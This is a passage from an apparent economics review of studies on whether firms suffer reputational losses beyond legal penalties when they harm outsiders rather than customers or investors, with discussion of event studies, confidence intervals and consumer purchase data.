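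Because of this exception, the findings on false accounting largely stand. The challenge is to the belief that firms also lose heavily from other wrongs, including those against customers and employees.

Further suits and expensive settlements are clearly legal costs, but press coverage is harder to separate from reputation. Most buyers learn about a firm's misconduct from the news. If parents read about sugar water and stop buying the juice, the loss is reputational in Karpoff's sense, even though it will be larger where coverage is heavier. By treating coverage as a separate cause, Haslem and colleagues may have removed some of the reputational loss they were looking for.

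Another possible reply is that their sample contains many milder cases. In the accounting study, regulators had investigated and found enough to act on, whereas a lawsuit requires only a plaintiff willing to file. *Incidence, Risk, and Disclosure of Corporate Litigation* (2026) shows how varied lawsuits are. Its 174,782 federal suits against listed companies, filed between 2006 and 2021, range from broken contracts and patent disputes to corruption and pollution. Suppose one suit in twenty reveals a wrong that costs the firm 5 percent of its value, and the others reveal nothing. The average fall would be 0.25 percent, which a researcher could easily mistake for legal costs.

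Research on securities suits supports this reply. *The merits of securities litigation and corporate reputation* (2024) examined whether weak class actions, which courts dismiss or defendants settle for a nuisance payment, damage a firm's reputation. These suits make up more than 70 percent of the total and do no lasting damage, according to Mays Business School's summary of the research, *Understanding the Real Impact of Securities Litigation on Corporate Reputation* (2025). Suits that expose serious fraud do damage reputations. On this account, the harm comes from the fraud a suit reveals, and being sued adds little.

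The 2024 study used *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies instead of share prices, because share prices are tied to the litigation. A larger fall in the price means larger claimed damages, and so a bigger suit. The drawback is that the list measures esteem rather than the terms on which firms trade.

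## How much do firms lose when they pollute or harm people they do not trade with?

When a news report first alleges that an American company has broken environmental law, its shares fall by about 1.7 percent on average. Firms lost about fifteen times as much in a single day when they first admitted to accounting trouble. Fines and clean-up bills are large enough to explain most or all of polluters' losses. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, concluded that polluters are disciplined mainly by the law and little by reputation.

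An earlier version, the 1999 paper by Karpoff and colleagues, covers 283 violations by listed companies and describes them in more detail. The researchers found the cases in the *Wall Street Journal* index and measured returns over the day of the first report and the day before.

The violations vary widely. Prosecutors charged FMC, a chemicals company, with giving the Environmental Protection Agency false figures for the carbon tetrachloride it had released into a West Virginia river. A storage tank at Kerr-McGee ruptured and spread radioactive gas over part of Oklahoma. New Jersey ordered PPG Industries to pay $31.5 million to clean up after a chromium plant it had once run. Only 19 of the 283 cases were criminal.

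The two versions give similar results. The figures for the later one come from Mirova's summary.

| | 1999 paper | 2005 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1980–1991 | 1980–2000 |
| Violations | 283 | 478 |
| Average return, first report is an allegation | −1.58% | −1.69% |
| Average return, first report is a formal charge or lawsuit | −1.92% | −1.58% |
| Mean fine or damage award | $9.4 million | $13.2 million |
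| Mean compliance or clean-up cost | $60.0 million | $93.6 million |

The later paper gives penalties in 2000 dollars, so inflation explains part of the increase. A few huge cases raise the means in both papers. Half of the fines and awards in the earlier sample were $600,000 or less, and Union Carbide's $350 million settlement over the poison gas leak in Bhopal, India, makes up almost half of their total.

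In 143 of the 283 earlier cases, the first report already announced an outcome, such as a settlement or a fine. Share prices rose by only 0.06 percent on average on these reports. Karpoff and colleagues think that investors already knew about most of these cases and had predicted the outcome fairly accurately. A fair comparison between the fall in value and the legal penalty should therefore leave these cases out.

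### Subtracting the legal penalties

Only 35 cases in the earlier sample began with an allegation or charge and had a known penalty. The firms in these cases lost 1.55 percent of their market value on average, while their legal penalties came to 1.70 percent of it. Because the penalties slightly exceeded the loss, none of the loss can be attributed to reputation.

Karpoff and colleagues also analyzed a larger group of 77 cases, which included penalties that newspapers had only reported as possible. Shares in this group fell by 2.11 percent, but the average penalty was more than a third of a firm's value. Five extreme cases account for most of the difference, including a $1.8 billion lawsuit against a company called Charter over dioxin poisoning. Investors evidently did not expect plaintiffs to get everything they asked for. Without those five cases, the average penalty was 2.85 percent of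 market value and shares fell by an average of 2.05 percent.

According to Mirova, the firms with penalty data in the 2005 paper lost an average of 0.62 percent of their value and paid legal penalties equal to 2.26 percent of it. Those figures include cases that first became public at settlement. Without them, the residual was about a fifth of the loss and could easily have been due to chance. For false accounting, the loss was far larger, and the residual was about two thirds of it.

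Karpoff and colleagues called the average reputational penalty negligible in 1999, but 35 cases are too few to establish that. The gap between the legal penalties and the firms' losses was 0.15 percentage points. Their test statistic implies a standard error, a measure of how far chance could move such a gap, of about 0.9 points. By the usual 95 percent criterion, the data are consistent with an average reputational loss of up to about 1.7 percent of a firm's value, which would be as much as the legal penalties. The data do rule out an average loss close to that from false accounting.

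Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that firms with larger legal penalties also lost more market value, which gives some further support to the view that investors mainly worry about legal costs. But the losses rose only with the fine or damage award, not with the clean-up cost, which was on average seven times as large. Investors may have known about many of the contaminated sites long before the first report, or the newspapers' estimates may have been poor. Until someone explains this, it is safer to conclude that legal costs are large enough to account for the losses than that they fully explain them.

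Karpoff and colleagues also left lawyers' fees and lost profits in the residual, so reputation's true part is probably smaller still.

They also mention another possible reason for the result: most of the violations may have done little harm. In 35 of the earlier cases, the company had recalled a product to avoid environmental penalties. American Motors, for instance, recalled 62,000 cars that broke clean-air rules. Few people would boycott a carmaker over that, whether the fumes reached its customers or other people. If many of the cases were this mild, the low average is weaker evidence of how markets treat serious harm to outsiders.

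The 1984 Bhopal leak killed more than 3,000 people immediately, and Union Carbide's shares fell by 31.5 percent, according to an earlier estimate that Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) cites in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*. But that fall doesn't show that customers had turned away. Investors couldn't know at the time how much a court would make the company pay, and a ruinous sum must have seemed possible. The residual, meaning the loss left after subtracting legal costs, is therefore close to useless here as a measure of reputational damage.

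### Repeating the study

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion about pollution. Jones and Rubin, for example, found that harmful environmental events seemed to do little damage to firms' reputations.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) checked this more directly in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They first repeated the 2005 analysis on violations from the same two decades, and again found that share prices fell but that the reputational penalty was too small to distinguish from zero. When they applied the method to more recent violations, they found that share prices fell by less and that the average reputational penalty was again indistinguishable from zero.

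The replication is not fully independent, because Wehrly also co-wrote the original, but it does show that the result did not depend on a particular period. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the firms' market values. If investors are mostly reacting to the expected legal penalties, we would expect share prices to fall by a smaller percentage.

Jacob Brady's undergraduate thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2018), used data up to 2016 and found that prospective legal penalties were larger on average than the fall in market value. Brady suggested that price reactions had weakened because investors now follow firms' environmental records more closely and are less surprised by a violation. If so, some of the loss may come before the news, and an event study would not measure it. A simpler explanation is that penalties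 have shrunk relative to firm value, but both could be true.

These studies all leave out polluters that have no share price. Wehrly's 2016 progress report, *Environmental violations, optimal deterrence, and reputational costs*, describes how he and three student assistants searched major newspapers for violations since 2000. They found many polluting towns and cities but had to exclude them for this reason. Privately owned companies are left out for the same reason. Violations that newspapers did not report are also missing, though these are unlikely to have done much damage to a firm's reputation.

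### Wrongs that carry no fine

The uncertainty about legal penalties would disappear if researchers could find wrongs for which nobody expected a penalty. Engelen, Enneking and colleagues (2025), in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations?*, tried to do this with human rights accusations. They used the database of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects accusations from campaign groups, the media and others. They studied multinationals based in the Global North that were accused of involvement in abuses in the Global South, such as modern slavery.

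According to Engelen and colleagues, investors had no reason to expect a legal penalty in any of these cases, so the whole price reaction should be reputational. They started with 420 accusations reported in major newspapers and kept 225. They dropped the rest because share prices were missing, other news could have affected the price, or the same firm had faced another accusation during the year used to estimate its normal returns.

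Over the five days centred on the first newspaper report, the average abnormal return was −0.15 percent. The standard deviation, which measures how much the returns varied from case to case, was 4.23 percent. Dividing it by the square root of the number of cases gives the standard error:

4.23% ÷ √225 = 4.23% ÷ 15 ≈ 0.28%

The 95 percent range, about two standard errors either side of the average, is −0.70 percent to +0.40 percent. The sample therefore rules out an average loss of more than about 0.7 percent. For a multinational worth $50 billion, that is $350 million, so a penalty that most managers would consider large could still have gone undetected. A shorter window gives a more precise estimate because it includes less unrelated news. Over three days, the average was −0.04 percent and the standard deviation was 2.25 percent, which rules out an average loss of more than about 0.3 percent.

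However, the paper's main table contains errors. An average of −0.15 percent with a standard error of 0.28 percent should give a test statistic of about −0.5, but the table has −0.0006. Neither value is close to significant, so the main conclusion still holds. For the 124 cases without a report from a campaign group, the table gives an average return of +4.77 percent. That cannot be right, because the average for the whole sample would then be about +2.6 percent.

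Several pairs of subgroups also have standard deviations of about 1.3 percent, too low to be consistent with 4.23 percent for the whole sample. If the lower figure were correct, the limit on the average loss over five days would be about 0.3 percent instead of 0.7. The finding of no large penalty holds whichever figure is wrong, but the comparisons between subgroups are not very reliable.

To test whether publicity makes a difference, Engelen and colleagues looked at how much newspapers covered the case, whether the headline named the firm, whether a campaign group had published a report, and how much people tweeted about the firm. None of these had a clear effect, except that coverage in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* was associated with returns more than 2 percentage points lower in two of their regressions. But in the table of subgroups, the average return for the 23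 cases these two papers covered is only −0.44 percent, which is hard to reconcile with such a large effect.

Engelen and colleagues repeated the analysis with weekly and monthly returns, in case investors had been slow to notice, and still found nothing significant. They got the same result when they counted from the day of the campaign group's report or the day the accusation entered the database.

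Some features of the sample would make any penalty look smaller. In 147 of the 225 cases, the accusation named a large number of companies at once, so customers who wanted to avoid the abuse might have had few alternatives. The sample also leaves out accusations that closely followed earlier ones, which removes some of the firms with the worst records. The average could also hide large losses at some firms. If one accusation in ten had cost the firm 6 percent of its value and the others nothing, the average loss would have been 0.6 percent, which the five-day result cannot rule out.

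Some of the victims may also have been counterparties rather than outsiders. Engelen and colleagues treat them all as outsiders, which is right for villagers whom a mine displaces or workers in a supplier's factory. But workers at a multinational's own foreign plant are its employees, and therefore counterparties. If counterparties can impose larger penalties, including some of them should have made the average loss larger, as should any lawsuits that investors expected, but share prices barely moved on average.

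The human rights study complements the pollution studies because share prices barely fell, so there was little loss to attribute to reputation or anything else. In the pollution studies, share prices clearly fell, but the estimate of how much was due to reputation depends on an uncertain subtraction.

### Do investors react more than they used to?

Most of the violations in the best-known study happened before social media and before investment funds routinely screened companies for environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. Investors might now expect customers and lenders to be less forgiving.

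Flammer (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction*, found that shareholders' reaction to environmental harm had grown. She searched the *Wall Street Journal* from 1980 to 2009 for terms such as "oil spill" and "hazardous waste", and found 156 reports of harmful conduct by listed American companies. Share prices fell over two days by an average of 0.42 percent in the 1980s (not statistically significant), 0.66 percent in the 1990s and 1.12 percent in the 2000s. The trend persisted when she allowed for differences in firm size, industry and type of harm.

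Brady and colleagues found the opposite. Unlike them, Flammer counted harmful conduct whether or not it broke the law, and her data end in 2009, several years before theirs. Either difference could help explain the conflict, but nobody has yet shown which trend is right.

Even a growing share-price reaction would not prove that reputational penalties had grown, because Flammer did not subtract legal costs. Suppose investors learn of a leak at a chemicals company worth $10 billion, and the leak has a one-in-four chance of leading to a $400 million legal bill. The expected cost is $100 million, so the shares should fall by 1 percent even if every customer, lender and employee keeps dealing with the company on the same terms. If a tougher law doubles the bill, the shares should fall by 2 percent, and the larger fall could be mistaken for a larger reputational penalty.

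The law did get tougher. Flammer reports that the number of federal environmental laws and amendments rose from about 70 in the early 1980s to roughly 120 in the early 2000s. She counts this as part of the growing pressure on firms to behave well, along with more press coverage and more demanding customers. That is reasonable for explaining why share prices react, but it means that her trend cannot separate legal losses from lost trade.

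The same problem affects her finding that a good record offers some protection. For the 47 harmful events with data on the firm's past conduct, shares fell less if an outside rating agency had credited the firm with more environmental strengths, and more if it had listed more environmental concerns. Flammer argues that a good record reassures investors that the harm was a one-off. Investors might also expect regulators to go easier on a first offender, in which case the difference would again reflect expected legal penalties.

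The human rights study avoids this difficulty. Engelen and colleagues compared how share prices responded to accusations from before and after June 2011, when the United Nations endorsed principles on companies' responsibility for human rights. They found no difference.

The wider literature also mostly reports raw price falls. *Shareholders and the environment* (Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens, 2021) reviews more than 100 event studies from four decades. After events that harmed the environment, the average fall was about 2 percent and the median 0.6 percent. The gap suggests that a few studies of disasters pull up the average. The median is close to Flammer's overall average of 0.65 percent.

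Capelle-Blancard and colleagues describe their review as a synthesis, not a formal meta-analysis. It covers very different events, from industrial accidents to the publication of emissions data, so its averages are only a rough guide to what is typical. They describe the average fall as temporary and conclude that such falls are far too small to discipline companies. Subtracting legal costs could only make the reputational part smaller, so that conclusion holds even without doing so.

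A dam owned by the Brazilian mining company Vale burst at Brumadinho in January 2019 and killed more than 250 people. Vale had been involved in a similar disaster before, yet its sustainability report for 2017 highlighted the land it protected and the share of its waste water that it recycled. Any penalty that investors or customers imposed on Vale after the earlier disaster was not enough to make its dams safe.

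### What very large samples add

Data companies now use software to collect news about corporate misconduct, which has made much larger studies possible. Muktadir-Al-Mukit studied 44,859 ESG incidents recorded by one such company, RepRisk, involving 2,309 listed American firms between 2007 and 2020. Share prices fell by 0.08 to 0.12 percent on average, causing losses of as much as $89.78 million.

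With so many incidents, even a tiny average fall is statistically significant, so the result establishes that investors react, but not that they react much. Expected legal costs could easily account for a fall of this size. A 0.1 percent fall takes $10 million off the value of a $10 billion firm, which equals the expected cost of a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million penalty. Muktadir-Al-Mukit doesn't claim to have isolated the effect of reputation, and expects regulatory costs to contribute to the fall.

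The sample averages about 19 incidents per firm, so the average reaction to one report could understate the total cost of a bad record, as with repeated discrimination suits. If every incident permanently reduced a firm's value by 0.1 percent, the average firm would have lost about 2 percent over the 14 years. That is still modest, and some of the loss would reflect legal costs rather than damage to reputation.

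*Reputational Risk* (2026), a study of American firms between 2007 and 2021, links environmental reputation risk to sudden crashes in a firm's share price. This could be because customers leave when bad news comes out, or because firms with poor environmental records are more likely to face a large and unexpected liability, so the link alone doesn't show that firms lose customers when they pollute.

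In Muktadir-Al-Mukit's data, prices generally fell significantly after social and governance incidents, but fell significantly after environmental incidents only when they were severe. This roughly fits the idea that investors worry more about harm to counterparties, since governance failures tend to harm a firm's own investors. But the categories don't sort cases by victim, so a social incident may involve either the firm's own workers or a community that has no dealings with it.

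The reaction was also stronger when influential media reported the incident. Engelen and colleagues found no such effect for human rights accusations. One possible reason is that a sample of 225 cases could easily miss differences of a tenth of a percent.

### Why financial materiality matters

Muktadir-Al-Mukit also found larger falls when an incident was financially material, meaning it concerned an issue likely to affect the company's financial results. He classified the incidents using the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board's list of the issues most likely to matter in each industry.

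Investors react more to incidents that are likely to cost the company money. This is not very surprising, but it suggests that they are responding to what they expect the incident to cost the company. If they were mainly expressing disapproval, or expected customers to punish every serious wrong, the harm to the victims should matter more than the firm's industry.

An incident can be material for legal or reputational reasons. Suppose a software company leaks its customers' data and a chemicals company leaks solvent into a river. The software company's main loss may be departing customers, while the chemicals company's may be the cost of a clean-up order. Both share prices fall, but only the software company's fall is mostly a reputational penalty. To isolate the reputational part, a researcher would have to subtract the expected legal cost of each incident, which is hard for 148 violations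 and much harder for 44,859. Sales figures can show more directly whether customers left.

The evidence on materiality is also mixed. Serafeim and Yoon, cited by Muktadir-Al-Mukit, found that share prices responded to financially material good news about ESG conduct but not to material bad news. Their data covered firms in many countries from 2010 to 2018, so the difference may come from the sample or from how each data company selects its news.

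If materiality matters, the law can change how investors respond to harm to outsiders. Dumping solvent in a river costs a firm little where nobody enforces the rules, but a lot where a regulator can order a clean-up. Mirova therefore advises analysts who score corporate controversies to give more weight to enforcement than to public outrage.

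## What do studies find when they compare the two kinds of wrong directly?

The 25 percent fall for false accounting and the 1.7 percent fall for pollution come from separate studies that differ in more than who was harmed. Many of the accounting cases began when the firm admitted to trouble, while the pollution figure covers allegations in the press. Researchers also had to subtract different costs in each case. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, even if customers and investors cared equally about every victim.

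A study that covers both kinds of wrong with one method, in one country and over the same years, avoids many of these problems. If its method overstated every loss by one percentage point, the difference between the two averages would still be right. But such a study can't remove other differences between the wrongs, or between the firms that commit them.

### American comparisons

*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993), an early comparison, sorted American cases into frauds on private parties such as customers and suppliers, frauds on government, false accounts and breaches of regulations. *Characteristics of Firm Misconduct and Effects on Capital Market Reactions* (Collien, Friedrich and Quick, 2023) summarises many such studies and lists 132 cases for Karpoff and Lott, from 1978 to 1987, with an average fall of 1.6 percent over two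 days. Where the misconduct affected outsiders, the losses were small and could have been due to chance.

These four groups don't exactly match the division between counterparties and outsiders. A government, for instance, is a customer when it overpays a contractor but an outsider when it loses tax revenue.

Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs divided their cases by victim in *Understanding the Penalties Associated with Corporate Misconduct* (2009). Their sample was three times as large, with 394 allegations from 1982 to 1996, and share prices fell by an average of 1.4 percent across all cases. The average fall was 0.80 percent for wrongs against outsiders, and the researchers attributed all of it to legal penalties. The average fall for wrongs against counterparties must therefore have been more than 1.4 percent, and would be 2 percent if the two groups were the same size.

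So investors did mark down firms that had harmed outsiders. The claim that these firms suffered no reputational penalty depends on subtracting expected legal costs from the fall in their value. Because that fall was only 0.80 percent, a small error in estimating those costs could change the conclusion. If investors had expected legal costs of only 0.5 percent of a firm's value, more than a third of the fall would have been reputational.

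Murphy and colleagues also checked whether the investors' forecasts came true. After an allegation, firms' earnings and analysts' forecasts of them tended to fall, and the firms' shares became riskier. These changes varied somewhat in size depending on the measure, but they were consistently larger when the victims traded with the firm. We would expect this if counterparties had left or demanded better terms. But earnings can also fall because a firm has to give up the profits of its misconduct, and a firm that has cheated its customers may have more of those profits to lose.

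Cancelled contracts are more direct evidence, because they show a counterparty changing its terms. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, found that some customers had ended or suspended their dealings with American companies that had committed crimes. Such a loss is reputational if the customer chose to leave, but closer to a legal penalty if the law bars a convicted firm from government work.

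*Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, however, found that American companies accused between 1978 and 2001 did about as well in the long run, in both share price and operating results, as similar companies that nobody had accused. The share price result is not surprising, since bad news already reflected in a price shouldn't lower it further. The operating results are harder to reconcile with a lasting loss of customers. The accused companies had meanwhile appointed more outside directors, which may have won back some trust. But the study pooled frauds on customers, investors and governments with regulatory violations, so it can't show whether firms recovered faster from one kind of wrong than from another.

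### Forty British announcements

The cleanest comparison comes from Armour and colleagues' British study, because the authorities normally announced each case and its penalty in a single statement.

The Financial Services Authority first sent the firm a private warning notice, to which it could reply. Most firms settled in the hope of a smaller fine, but the regulator still published a final notice, so a firm couldn't keep its case out of the sample by settling. Shareholders were also very unlikely to sue afterwards, because Britain had no effective equivalent of the American class action. Soon after the study period ended in January 2011, the authorities began announcing investigations before completing them.

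Armour and colleagues collected all 341 enforcement statements that the regulator and the London Stock Exchange issued over ten years. Most concerned individuals or unlisted companies, which have no share price. That left 83, of which 40 were clean enough to use.

They then sorted these 40 by who had borne the harm, whatever rule the firm had broken:

| Victims | Type of misconduct | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
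| Customers or investors | Mis-selling of financial products | 10 |
| | Late announcements to the market | 6 |
| | Misleading advertisements | 2 |
| | Other, such as failing to keep clients' money separate | 8 |
| Outsiders | Failure to report transactions properly | 7 |
| | Weak checks on money laundering | 4 |
| | Market misconduct | 2 |
| | Other | 1 |

Deutsche Bank appears in both halves of the table because trading for its own benefit harmed a client in one case and outsiders in another. In 2004 the regulator fined the bank's subsidiary Morgan Grenfell for buying shares that a client was about to trade, which made the client pay more. In 2006 it fined the bank itself for trading in shares of Scania, a truck maker, while arranging a sale of them. That trading moved the price and misled other potential investors.

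The results for the three days around each announcement, as percentages of a firm's market value, were:

| | Customers or investors (26 cases) | Outsiders (14 cases) | All 40 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average abnormal return | −2.62% | +0.24% | −1.68% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% | 0.15% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.12% |
| Residual | −2.31% | +0.43% | −1.41% |

Firms that had wronged customers or investors lost far more than they had to pay. The others lost nothing on average.

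Armour and colleagues also put back the cases they had removed, starting with the most reliable. The pattern was the same in all three enlarged samples. In the largest, with 80 cases, the average return was −1.32 percent for wrongs against customers or investors and +0.12 percent for wrongs against outsiders. The fall in the first group was smaller than in the original sample, which is unsurprising because the restored cases include leaks and unclear announcements.

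### Nine times the fine, or five?

The study is best known for its finding that reputational losses are nearly nine times as large as fines. This ratio compares the residual with the fine alone:

1.41% ÷ 0.15% ≈ 9.4

But firms also had to pay compensation, which was almost as large. Including it gives

1.41% ÷ 0.27% ≈ 5.2

Both ratios are correct, but the lower one is right for comparing reputational losses with everything the law made a firm pay. In their conclusion, Armour and colleagues describe the losses as about nine times the fines and compensation combined, which their own figures don't support.

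The average fine of 0.19 percent for the outsider cases also looks far too high. The largest fine in that group was the £6.4 million that Deutsche Bank paid over Scania, which would be 0.19 percent of the value of a firm worth about £3.3 billion. All 14 firms were large financial groups worth more than that, so none of their fines can have reached 0.19 percent. Correcting the average would lower the outsider residual from +0.43 percent to about +0.24 percent and raise both ratios for the whole sample. The problem doesn't affect the 26 other cases, where the residual is about seven and a half times the fines and compensation.

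A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a large reputational penalty, because British legal penalties were tiny. Half the firms paid 0.01 percent of their value or less, and two small companies that were late with market news paid nothing. If fines had been ten times as large and customers had reacted the same way, the ratio would have been much lower.

### How much can 14 cases show?

An average of +0.24 percent suggests that investors didn't mind at all when a firm harmed outsiders. But the average of 14 share price movements is very imprecise. The reported t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is 0.22, so the standard error is

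0.24% ÷ 0.22 ≈ 1.09%

With so few cases, the 95 percent range extends about 2.16 standard errors either side of the average:

0.24% ± 2.16 × 1.09% ≈ −2.1% to +2.6%

The data are therefore consistent with an average loss of about 2 percent, or almost £500 million for a firm of average size in the sample. After subtracting the reported fines, the reputational penalty could still be about 1.8 percent. The 0.80 percent fall that Murphy and colleagues found for wrongs against outsiders is well within the range, so the British and American results don't conflict.

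Adding the less reliable cases helps only a little. The largest sample has 23 cases with outsider victims, and its range still includes a loss of about 1.7 percent. If returns varied as much as they did among the original 14, a researcher would need about 130 cases for a four-in-five chance of detecting an average loss of 1 percent. Armour and colleagues wrote in a 2011 draft that reputational losses were "confined to" misconduct affecting people who trade with the firm, but 14 cases are too few to establish that.

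The other half of the finding, on wrongs against customers or investors, is more secure. The range for these 26 wrongs runs from a loss of about 5 percent to one of 0.2 percent, so the size of the loss is uncertain but some loss is likely. Armour and colleagues also used a rank test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme cases because it uses the order of the returns and whether they are positive or negative. By that test, chance would produce a result this strong less than once in a thousand times.

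The gap between the two groups was 2.86 percentage points. The standard errors of the two averages imply a t-statistic of about 1.8, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in twenty. When Armour and colleagues compared the residuals of the same 40 firms in a regression, however, they found a gap of 2.8 points that chance would produce only one time in a thousand. They don't explain why the two calculations differ so much, and the weaker result is safer to rely on.

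The firms in the two groups are also very different. The outsider cases all involve large financial groups, such as Barclays, HSBC and UBS. The other cases include several banks and insurers, but also the retailer Woolworths, the sofa chain Land of Leather and some very small companies on the Stock Exchange's junior market. Bad news usually moves a small company's share price by a larger percentage, whoever the victim is.

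Armour and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with controls for the firm's size, the amount it had to pay, whether it was a financial company and whether the announcement came after the financial crisis began in mid-2007. The gap between the two kinds of wrong fell from 2.8 to 1.5 points, so these factors may account for almost half of it. The remaining gap was still statistically significant, with about a one-in-thirty chance of a gap at least that large if the two kinds did not differ. Reputational losses were about 2 points larger after mid-2007, but this increase was closely tied to three of the small companies. With those three left out, firms that wronged customers or investors still suffered a reputational loss.

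Five financial groups, including Deutsche Bank and HSBC, appear in both halves of the sample. Comparing the two kinds of case within each group would remove most differences between firms, but five pairs would be too few to support a conclusion.

### Were the wrongs equally serious?

Controlling for size and industry doesn't rule out the possibility that the wrongs against outsiders were simply less harmful. Half of those 14 cases were failures to file transaction reports, which the regulator uses to spot insider dealing and other abuses. Somebody may have lost money because the regulator missed something, but nobody could name the victim. In the four money-laundering cases, the regulator fined banks for poor checks, which doesn't show that criminals had used the banks. Only one of the 14 firms paid compensation, of £300,000, compared with ten of the 26 other firms, including a Lloyds subsidiary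 that paid £140 million over mis-sold mortgage policies.

The British results therefore fit almost as well with another explanation, that investors may react to serious harm with identifiable victims, whether or not those victims trade with the firm. If so, we can infer little from the study about what would happen to a bank that ruined thousands of people who did no business with it.

The fines in the paper's list of cases are some evidence against this explanation. The regulator's manual said that fines should reflect the seriousness of the offence, and the median fine was £1.25 million for wrongs against outsiders and about £325,000 for wrongs against customers or investors. That doesn't suggest that the regulator thought the outsider cases trivial. Fines are only a rough guide to seriousness, though, since the regulator also considered what would deter a firm, and a fine large enough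 to deter a sofa retailer may not deter a large bank.

In the regression, firms with larger fines and compensation did not suffer larger reputational losses. In the study's small test for lost profits, the losses also did not differ clearly between mis-selling and lapses such as careless handling of confidential data, where customers may have lost nothing yet. If investors were mainly reacting to the amount of harm already done, mis-selling should have led to larger losses. A firm's reputation seems to have suffered when customers learned that they were at risk, as the price premium theory predicts.

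A better test would include outsiders who had suffered obvious and serious harm. The studies of pollution and human rights abuses include such victims and also found no clear reputational penalty, but they have no matching group of wronged customers to compare them with.

Another approach is to keep the offence the same and vary the victims. *Bribery Business as Usual*, a study of American enforcement against companies that paid bribes, comes close to this. Bribery's most direct victims are mostly outsiders, such as honest competitors and the public in the country concerned. In many cases, though, the authorities also accused the company of misleading its investors with false accounts. Share prices fell by 5.66 percent in a day in those cases, and by 1.15 percent where bribery was the sole charge.

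Fines also averaged $57.67 million when the accounts were false, compared with $4.28 million when they were not. That difference could explain the whole gap in share prices for a company worth about $1.2 billion, but less of it for a larger one. Some of the rest may come from the correction of inflated share prices, and companies that falsified their accounts may have paid bigger bribes. Even so, the comparison suggests that bribery alone costs a company little and that deceiving investors accounts for much of the damage.

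### Germany and Japan

Collien and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the victim from the effect of the crime in a newer sample. They searched German newspapers for crimes by listed companies between 2010 and 2019 and found 96 usable cases, 62 of which harmed counterparties. Share prices fell an average of 3.2 percent over three days, or 1.9 percent without the six cases of false accounting.

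Their regressions control for the category of crime, such as corruption or tax evasion, and for the firm's size, age and profitability. With these controls, share prices fell by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more when the victims were counterparties. The difference was consistent only when they excluded false accounting, where a few cases had extreme losses. Even then, their most conservative method gave a difference of 1.5 points, with a range from slightly below zero to about 3 points. The estimated gap supports the British result and is close to the 1.5 points that Armour and colleagues found with controls.

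Unlike Armour and colleagues, they did not subtract legal penalties, so the gap may partly reflect larger fines or compensation for wrongs against counterparties. Price-fixing and other competition offences cost firms only 1.15 percent on average, though customers are the usual victims. This fits the prediction that a firm loses little business when its customers have no better alternative.

The German results for money laundering look quite unlike the British ones. Share prices fell after all five cases, by an average of 6.3 percent. But the median fall was 1.8 percent, so two of the five firms must account for more than four fifths of the total. Investors may also have expected much heavier penalties than the £750,000 to £2.3 million that British banks had paid some years earlier. Without an estimate of the penalties investors expected, the German cases can't show that money laundering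 damaged any firm's reputation, only that investors don't always ignore it.

Evidence from Japan is harder to fit with the theory. In *Reputational Penalties in Japan*, Tanimura and Okamoto (2013) found significant losses of market value among companies involved in scandals. Collien and colleagues put the average fall at 5.1 percent, across 160 cases from 2000 to 2008. Since legal penalties for Japanese companies were negligible, Tanimura and Okamoto concluded that the losses were mainly reputational. They used categories similar to Karpoff and Lott's (fraud on private parties, fraud on government, false accounts and regulatory violations), plus fraud by individuals. According to Collien and colleagues, the category made no difference to the size of the loss.

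The study covered 160 cases in five categories, so it could have missed a moderate difference, and its categories only roughly indicate who the victims were. Still, fines can't explain the losses if there were hardly any fines. Japanese customers and business partners may have been less willing to deal with a disgraced company, even if it hadn't harmed them.

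## Do buyers punish firms for harming other people?

A share price reflects what investors expect a firm's customers to do. In the early 2020s, researchers began to check what customers actually do by matching shopping records with news of misconduct. Some found that people bought noticeably less from firms accused of pollution or human rights abuses. This finding is the most direct challenge to the view that only the law penalizes firms for harming outsiders. Other researchers, using similar records, found almost no reaction.

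Christensen, De George and colleagues (2023) studied weekly sales by brand at about 50,000 American shops between 2012 and 2019 in *Consumer Responses to the Revelation of Corporate Social Irresponsibility*. They included only social incidents, such as forced labour, that RepRisk had rated severe. Sales showed no consistent change after all 2,439 incidents, or after the 402 that drew hostile press coverage. Sales fell only after the 76 that also drew unusually heavy coverage, by 5.8 percent for four weeks. When they compared each affected brand with one of the same type that had similar earlier sales and growth, the fall shrank to 1.6 percent over five weeks.

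The reaction appears larger and longer-lasting in households' own purchase records. *How Does ESG Shape Consumption?* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracks purchases by 40,000 to 60,000 American households that scan the shopping they bring home. After an ESG scandal, households spent 5 to 10 percent less on the firm's products for at least six months, compared with similarly priced products of the same type that they also bought.

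Meier, Servaes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Care About ESG?*, also used shop records, but tracked individual products from large listed firms. Each additional negative story lowered a product's monthly sales by about 1.1 percent over the next three months. When they compared products in the news with matched products whose makers were not in the news, sales fell by 10 percent and the drop lasted six months.

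Two other teams used mobile phone location data to count visits to shops. *Consumers' Reaction to Corporate ESG Performance* (Duan, Li and Michaely, 2023) found about 1.2 percent fewer visits in the month after an incident. Based on the paper's estimate of how visits relate to revenue, that is roughly half a percent of sales. *Do Consumers Vote with Their Feet in Response to Negative ESG News?* (Dube, Lee and Wang, 2026) found no significant change on average.

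| Study | Measure | News | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christensen and colleagues | Weekly sales by brand, 2012–2019 | Severe social incidents | No consistent change; −5.8% or −1.6% after the 76 most visible |
| Houston and colleagues | Household purchases, 2008–2019 | Sharp rises in a firm's ESG risk score | −5% to −10% for at least six months |
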